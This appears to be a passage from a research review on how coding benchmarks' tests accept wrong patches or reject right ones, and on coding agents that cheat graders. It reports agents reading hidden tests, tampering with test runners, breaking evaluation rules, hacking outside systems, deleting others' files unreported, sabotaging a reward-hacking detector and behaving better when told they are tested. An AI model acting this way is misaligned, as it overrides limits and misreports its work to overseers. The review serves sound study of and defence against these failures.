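METR also converted the results into task lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on issues that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR is confident that tests greatly overstate this length, but less confident about the exact figures, because SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks. The evidence that acceptance by maintainers improves more slowly than test scores is weak. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, and it largely disappeared when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

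METR doesn't take the gap as evidence of a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. They may also have recognised some of the human changes from the project's history, in which case the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

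Hiding the author's identity was important because distrust of AI could otherwise have been mistaken for a fault in the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, and 21 were more willing. The survey always asked about human authors first and worded the two questions differently, so the true effect of authorship is probably smaller.

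### Wrong programs that pass

Researchers had found years earlier that tests accepted wrong programs on much simpler tasks. In 2022, DeepMind's team behind AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, read one accepted program for each of 50 problems. Of the programs that passed the contest tests the team had collected, about 12 per problem, 62% were wrong. The team then made new inputs by altering the old ones, and kept those on which 30 known correct solutions gave the same output. This raised the average to about 200 tests per problem and cut the share of wrong programs to 4%. However, 46% of accepted programs were still either wrong or used a method too slow for large inputs.

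Liu, Xia and colleagues did the same for HumanEval in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced a testing tool called EvalPlus. They increased the number of tests about 80-fold and rescored existing models. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so roughly one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests had a bug those tests missed.

Writing more tests is harder for a change to a large project, because the input may be a whole database or web request. Wang and colleagues' tool, PatchDiff, instead gives a language model both the AI's patch and the developer's and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. Including the patches that failed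 the projects' own tests, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, trying to create any point produced an error about imaginary coordinates, even when there were none. The developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The AI's patch turned the check off in that mode, which removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

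In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.8% of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35.

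In one task, 25 patches sent a database password to another program without first converting it to text. The original test used only a text password, so all 25 passed it, but they would fail if the password were a number. A maintainer might have accepted them anyway, so part of the difference between 11% and 19.8% could come from how strictly each team defined a correct patch. Wang and colleagues counted only certain mistakes and studied three older tools.

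Both figures are well below the share that METR's maintainers refused. One would expect this gap if many refusals concerned the quality of working code, which extra tests don't measure.

### Right programs that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

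One issue asked a diagram-drawing tool to show the data types that programmers had noted in their code. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import the function by that name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue, so if a correct fix names the function differently, the import fails before any test can run. In another problem, the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one.

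The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were chosen because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more flawed problems among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. METR's maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a correct patch for only one of the issues. These findings can all be roughly right, because a test can be unfair and still mostly reject patches that are wrong for other reasons.

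An unfair test can also reward a model for remembering details of a project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from their descriptions. The tests for one of these problems required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had introduced a parameter of that name around that version. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

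OpenAI later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. Human reviewers chose the second problem as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while the review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%.

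False rejection also affects training. If the tests require a name that the description doesn't give, a correct program that uses a different name gets the same reward as a useless one. GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from if none of the sampled programs uses the required name, and it reinforces the guess if one does.

### Why hard tasks suffer most

The share of wrong programs among those that pass depends on the model's success rate as well as on the tests. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that the tests accept. If the tests accept every right program, then

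$$\text{share of passing programs that are wrong}=\frac{(1-p)\,f}{p+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and the tests accept 10% of the wrong ones.

| Attempts that are right | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Passing programs that are wrong | The same, if tests accept 1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 29% | 4% |
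| 2% | 20 | 98 | 83% | 33% |

The tests are equally good in every row. A pass on the easy task is strong evidence that the program is right, but a program that passes on the hard task is probably wrong. If the tests also rejected half of the right programs on the hard task, the share of passing programs that are wrong would rise to 91%.

Training doesn't correct the imbalance. As with the compile-only reward, the best policy under a KL penalty no longer produces programs that fail the tests, but it keeps the original ratio of correct to incorrect programs among those that pass. On the hard task, a model could pass its tests every time while 83% of its programs were wrong.

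SWE-bench's tests probably pass more than 10% of wrong patches. If the strengthened tests of Yu and colleagues are right, the top agent resolved 62.2% of the issues and got 37.8% wrong, and the original tests had passed 44% of those wrong patches (16.6 of the 37.8 percentage points). Good agents' wrong patches are nearly correct, so they are harder for tests to catch than a weak model's obvious failures.

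Weak tests are also a problem on the harder tasks in SWE-bench Pro. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of these tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

### Tests written by models

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write their additional tests. It first wrote tests for the issue, then added tests for any relevant lines of code that the first ones didn't run. Finally, it wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The first step exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. The second step raised this to 198 and the third to 251, for about $5 per strengthened task.

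Like the old tests, some of the new ones included requirements specific to the developer's patch. GPT-5 had tried to remove these, but people who read the results found them in 53 tasks and had to correct them. If Yu and colleagues leave those tasks out, the share of rejected patches falls from 19.8% to 15.2%.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, built a training collection that needs no issues or existing tests. An agent picks a working feature in an open-source project, removes its code and writes a description of what the feature should do. It then writes tests from the outputs of the original code, and replaces any check that the description doesn't justify, such as the exact wording of an error message. Several further checks follow:

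- **Consistency.** The system runs the tests in six fresh copies of the environment. They must fail in the two copies without the feature and pass in all four with the original code. This exposes tests whose results vary from run to run.
- **Leaks.** Another agent tries to recover the deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it. If it can, the task goes.
- **Agreement.** A coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent compares its own judgment of each attempt with the test verdict. A faulty test in either direction removes the task.
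- **Difficulty.** A strong model makes several attempts, and the task stays only if some pass and some fail.

This left 5,545 tasks in 23 programming languages. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model, trained on them with GRPO and a pass/fail reward, improved on five outside benchmarks. Its score on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. The agreement check depends on a language model's judgment, so it can miss mistakes that the reviewing agent shares with the agent that wrote the tests.

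Running tests repeatedly is slow, and a test can run without being useful. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge new tests by reading them. It predicts whether a test will run, whether it will reach code that the other tests don't, and whether it will catch bugs that the researchers planted. Its average F1 score was 0.69 out of 1. The model may be accurate enough to discard unpromising tests before running the rest, but it would make many errors if it were the only check. It also can't replace running the finished code, because it only judges tests.

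None of this measures whether a maintainer would want the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that tries to. Maintainers of 36 projects turned their own standards for merging code into tests and scoring guides for 150 tasks. Each task's author had to try to write a wrong solution that the checks would accept and a correct one that they would reject. One check runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug.

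One task was to write a single function for printing all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, so ordinary tests would pass. But if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this grounds for rejection. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

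Cognition reports far fewer grading errors on its own benchmark than on SWE-bench Pro, though the company made this assessment itself. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, so the 150 tasks took over 6,000 hours. Language models also grade the style of the code, and their grades have the same weaknesses as those of any model judge.

### How much error training tolerates

Some verifier errors do little harm. Suppose a verifier makes mistakes at random, accepting a wrong program with probability $f$ and rejecting a right one with probability $g$. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a right program earns $1-g$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$. The difference is

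$$(1-g)-f=1-f-g$$

With perfect verdicts the difference would be 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average policy gradient, so random errors just multiply it by $1-f-g$. With 10% errors of each kind, the average gradient is 80% of its full strength. Learning is slower and noisier, but still goes in the right direction as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1.

An experiment on mathematics fits this calculation. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues reversed 40% of the rewards while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which by the formula leaves only a fifth of the signal. The model's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when all the rewards were correct. Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards, so a model from another family might have tolerated fewer reversed rewards.

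However, faulty tests make systematic errors. If a test never uses a numeric password, every patch that mishandles one passes, so the errors don't average out over more samples. The model can learn to repeat the mistake, and some agents deliberately look for such gaps.

CodeMidas provides the closest evidence on errors of this kind. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a model on about 8,000 tasks that hadn't been cleaned and filtered, and another on a random 3,000 of those that had. The model trained on the smaller set did better on all three benchmarks they compared. Filtering also removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the screening model, so faulty tests may explain only part of the difference.

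## Coding agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming such processors. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Within days, outside programmers reran some of the published kernels and got very different results. One kernel reported to be about 150 times as fast as the standard version was three times slower.

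### Speed as a reward

The AI CUDA Engineer used speed to choose among kernels written by language models, without retraining the models. The models wrote many candidates for each task, and the system compared each candidate's output and speed with the standard version's. The fastest candidates that passed the output check became the starting point for the next round.

The score was the standard version's running time divided by the candidate's. If the standard version takes 3 milliseconds, a rewrite that takes 2 milliseconds scores 1.5. A candidate that skips the calculation and finishes in 0.02 milliseconds scores 150. Unless the output check rejects it, the search ranks it above every rewrite that does the calculation.

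Sakana AI confirmed that its output check had failed. Some kernels had exploited a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation that meant a correct answer left over from the standard version could pass for the kernel's own output. The company found other loopholes, tightened the checks, and said it would revise the paper. In September 2025, its researchers published robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

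CompCoder's blank programs exploited an equally simple gap, but they could score no higher than a correct program. A speed score has no upper limit, so the worst measurement error produces the highest score, much like the rare scoring errors that defeat a KL penalty. Capping the score would limit the damage, and rerunning every extreme result separately on new inputs would catch many errors.

### How often coding agents cheat

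A maintainer may reject a patch that is honest but inadequate, so rejections don't show how often agents cheat. Measuring how often an agent passes in a way the task was meant to rule out is harder, because someone has to read what the agent did. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that work by changing the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the problem descriptions. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a test expects 5 for the list 3, 7, 2, no program that follows the description can pass, so every pass counts as cheating. According to a summary by NIST, the US standards institute, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

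*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on two benchmarks for cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie.

A third set of results came from the team's own benchmark, which used 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. The team left a folder with the solution and the hidden tests where the agent could find it, and used software to record every access to those files. The four models, given no warning, opened the files in 23% to 45% of runs. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, opened them most often, although it had cheated least of the four on ImpossibleBench.

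A model's rate of cheating on one benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to another. The rates differ partly because of what counts as cheating. A note in the planted folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Reading the tests invalidates a benchmark result, but a user might not mind it.

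The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied clearer violations in its cybersecurity evaluations, where agents have to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string while following written rules about what they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI attributes the differences between models to how developers trained them.

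In one case, a configuration mistake had made a task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Other attempts have succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Agents also look for existing solutions when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from the large software projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs per task. Although Gui had blocked the network and removed every trace of later versions of the code, almost every model looked for the finished fix. Some searched the project's history for newer changes, some examined deleted data in the version-control system, and others searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or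 the hidden tests.

In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks are usually made by rewinding a project to an earlier state, so the fix might still be stored somewhere. It searched several places for it, found nothing and then did the task. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 4.8 took only one action that Gui recorded as suspicious, on a task where checking the installed software was a normal part of the work.

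Gui's counts probably include some innocent behaviour. The most serious of the three categories includes listing the installed libraries, which an engineer might do for ordinary reasons. The agents could read the code but not change it, which left them fewer honest ways to make progress. Gui's conclusion that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

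Agents attempted shortcuts more often on harder tasks, as Roth and colleagues also found. One possible reason is that, in pass/fail training, a shortcut that passes earns a larger share of the rewards when the agent rarely solves the task honestly. Similarly, wrong programs make up a larger share of the passes on hard tasks.

### Low rates in the newest models

Some of the newest models cheat much less on at least one independent test. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary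 it should respect. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
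| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The two Claude figures and the Grok figure come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, so a low rate is achievable. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

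A model may cheat more in ordinary use than on a test, however. In a small test in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the testers told the model it was being tested. A model that can recognise a test without being told might also cheat less during it. The small test used different tasks from Gray Swan's, so it doesn't show that the 4.1% is too low, but it is a reason to check cheating rates on real work as well.

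### What training on exploitable tasks teaches

An agent that learns a shortcut on one task may use it or a similar one on others. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings where a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary for the empty file.

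They then compared four open models with later versions trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning. The later version cheated more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The rate roughly quadrupled in coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

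Training can also replace a general skill with a shortcut. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to work out a logical rule from examples, and the verifier checked only whether their answers gave the right result for each example. A list of those results therefore earned the same reward as a rule that also worked on new cases. Models trained with this verifier stopped looking for rules and listed the results instead.

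*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in ways its training had never rewarded. The researchers took a model trained only to predict text, gave it documents or prompts describing ways to cheat, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew to be exploitable. The resulting model cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the detector in 12% of runs.

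After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model generalised from the meaning of what it did. Pretraining text associates cheating with untrustworthy characters, so a model that learns to cheat in training may also take on those characters' other traits.

Later experiments have found a weaker effect or none. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a partial replication in open models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo. Some runs produced serious misconduct. Misconduct was more common without a KL penalty, when the model reasoned openly about the cheat. With the penalty, the model could learn to cheat without discussing it in its written reasoning, so the penalty may make cheating harder to spot.

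Another group trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of exploitable coding tasks. The group used only reinforcement learning and didn't tell the models that shortcuts existed. Both models learned to cheat, and both also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to cheat before doing so, and in one environment it tampered with the software that ran the tests so that the tests always reported success.

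But both models scored close to zero on six tests of wider misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. Partway through training, the researchers also tried to provoke wider misconduct by telling the models in an added prompt that cheating was completely unacceptable. Rewards dipped and then recovered as the models learned to ignore the prompt, but no wider misconduct appeared.

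The researchers think the models learned a set of tricks for coding tasks rather than a general tendency to cheat. Their models searched an unfamiliar environment only briefly and often missed an easy exploit. Several differences from Anthropic's experiment could explain the milder outcome. Anthropic's documents presented reward hacking as a single recognisable kind of behaviour, which may have linked it to a bad character. The developers of GPT-OSS and Kimi had also already trained them to behave well. Both models still became broadly misaligned when the same researchers trained them to imitate insecure code.

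Learning to cheat can therefore lead to serious misconduct under some conditions, but nobody has yet isolated which condition is decisive. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

### Reward-seeking

A model can cheat without knowing anything about rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will be rewarded and acts on it. A well-known example of hacking without reward-seeking is a boat in a video game that learned to spin in circles because that scored points, though it had no concept of a reward. A model seeks reward without hacking when it sees that it could write the expected answers into its program but solves the problem properly because it thinks the grader would probably notice. Such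 a model behaves well only as long as it expects someone to check.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, developed a way to measure this tendency. Asking the model wouldn't be reliable, because it can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Instead, they changed the belief and watched the behaviour:

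1. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and textbooks saying that graders reward one style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

With $f$ for the first style, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes } f)$$

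where the other authority always wants the opposite. Suppose the style is a compact one-line way of building a list in Python, as opposed to a loop. If the first copy uses it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Setting two authorities against each other matters, because a model that only heard about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

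Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the course of reinforcement learning. The gap stayed small when two other authorities disagreed, such as users and the leadership, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task, but this belief made little difference for the early version.

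To check the method, they measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The average gap for GPT-OSS-120b was 33 points before that training and 86 after. The gap changed much less for the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned the habit less thoroughly. GPT-OSS-120b's starting gap of 33 points means that an ordinary released model already tended to favour the grader on this task.

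The o3 result comes from one training run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect. This result can't overturn the finding for o3, since Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, but it shows that RLVR doesn't always make a model follow its grader.

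Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested two Olmo 3 models, and the one with further training, including RLVR, cheated more. If both results hold, Olmo learned to exploit flaws in tasks without learning to aim for what the grader rewards. Meinke illustrates this combination with the boat.

Reward-seeking would make other safety tests less useful. A model that does whatever it expects to be rewarded will score well on a test of honesty if it thinks the test rewards honesty, so its score is weak evidence of what it does when nobody is grading. Punishing the model for misconduct may not help, because it could update its belief about what the grader rewards.

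### Hidden tests and sealed environments

The simplest way to stop an agent from copying expected answers is to hide the answers from it, as RLEF did with its hidden tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in ImpossibleBench, cheating almost disappeared. This only works if the agent can't get access to the tests. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, agents opened the planted files in 359 of 2,183 runs, and in 339 of those they read the tests.

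Visible tests can lead agents to cheat even if the agents can't change them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that when agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round without having seen anyone else do so.

A sealed environment goes further by blocking the internet and removing leftover solutions, which can change scores considerably. NIST reports that when Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, cut off access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, models' performance fell by about 15%. Gui cites a finding by Cursor, the coding tool company, that one leading model had retrieved most of its successful fixes instead of working them out.

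Gui's own experiment shows that agents still search for the answer after leaks are sealed. But if the search never succeeds during training, runs that include one earn no more on average than runs that don't, so the policy gradient doesn't reinforce searching. This makes sealing the best-supported defence against known leaks. It can't protect against unnoticed weaknesses, like those that led to the AI CUDA Engineer's errors.

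### Instructions not to cheat

Telling an agent not to cheat takes almost no effort and often helps. Roth and colleagues tested increasingly specific instructions. Each figure below is the percentage of about 88 runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
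| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Avoid using leaked information | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Don't open solutions or tests | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Don't read this folder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

The general warning is the most realistic, because a developer can't name a flaw they don't know about. In four of the models, it only about halved the cheating rate, while precise instructions almost eliminated cheating. Gemini's increase after the general warning could be chance, but the warning clearly didn't help. One GLM agent, told not to read the folder's contents, reasoned that running the files might still be allowed.

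Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a similar pattern with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under it, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had some success with letting the model stop and say that it couldn't do the task, which is sensible when a test is impossible and the model could otherwise only fail or cheat.

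Instructions are therefore worth using, but a model's compliance with them is weak evidence of honesty, because a reward-seeking model could treat a warning as a sign that someone is checking.

### Reviewing what agents did

Reading a sample of an agent's work can reveal shortcuts that tests weren't designed to catch. Kouremetis checked each of the 1,518 runs in the cybersecurity study and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when models weren't instructed not to cheat. Under that condition, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Two earlier audits of similar tasks found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and runs, but the gap suggests that a less thorough review can miss a lot of cheating.

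The sample also has to be large enough to include cheating, and someone has to recognise it. If 1% of passing runs involve cheating, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such run, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

Asking an agent whether it cheated can't replace reviewing its runs. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI uses another language model to flag suspicious runs, so it can check far more runs, and has people review the ones behind its published results. It treats the automatic figures as a minimum because the monitor misses some cases.

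When agents work together, rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop others from copying it. Vaid's 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had actually rejected one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A reviewer should therefore remove rejected work from the shared record, though Vaid's abstract reports no test of this.

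### Permitting the shortcut during training

One counterintuitive countermeasure, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. A model that then exploits the tests is following instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobedience. The developer leaves this permission out of the prompt when people use the model.

In Anthropic's experiment, this reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in over 99% of training runs. The result supports the idea that what a model learns from cheating depends on what the cheating means in context. The experiment with GPT-OSS and Kimi tested the opposite prompt, which condemned cheating, and found no added harm. That result does not support the idea, but a model that ignores a prompt altogether may not learn much from violating it.

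Permission to take a shortcut doesn't stop the model from learning it, and a model trained this way may still use the shortcut later. Permission also can't help with reward-seeking if the model learns to do whatever earns reward under each prompt. It is best used as a second defence, after developers have sealed the environment as well as they can, to limit the harm from a shortcut they missed.
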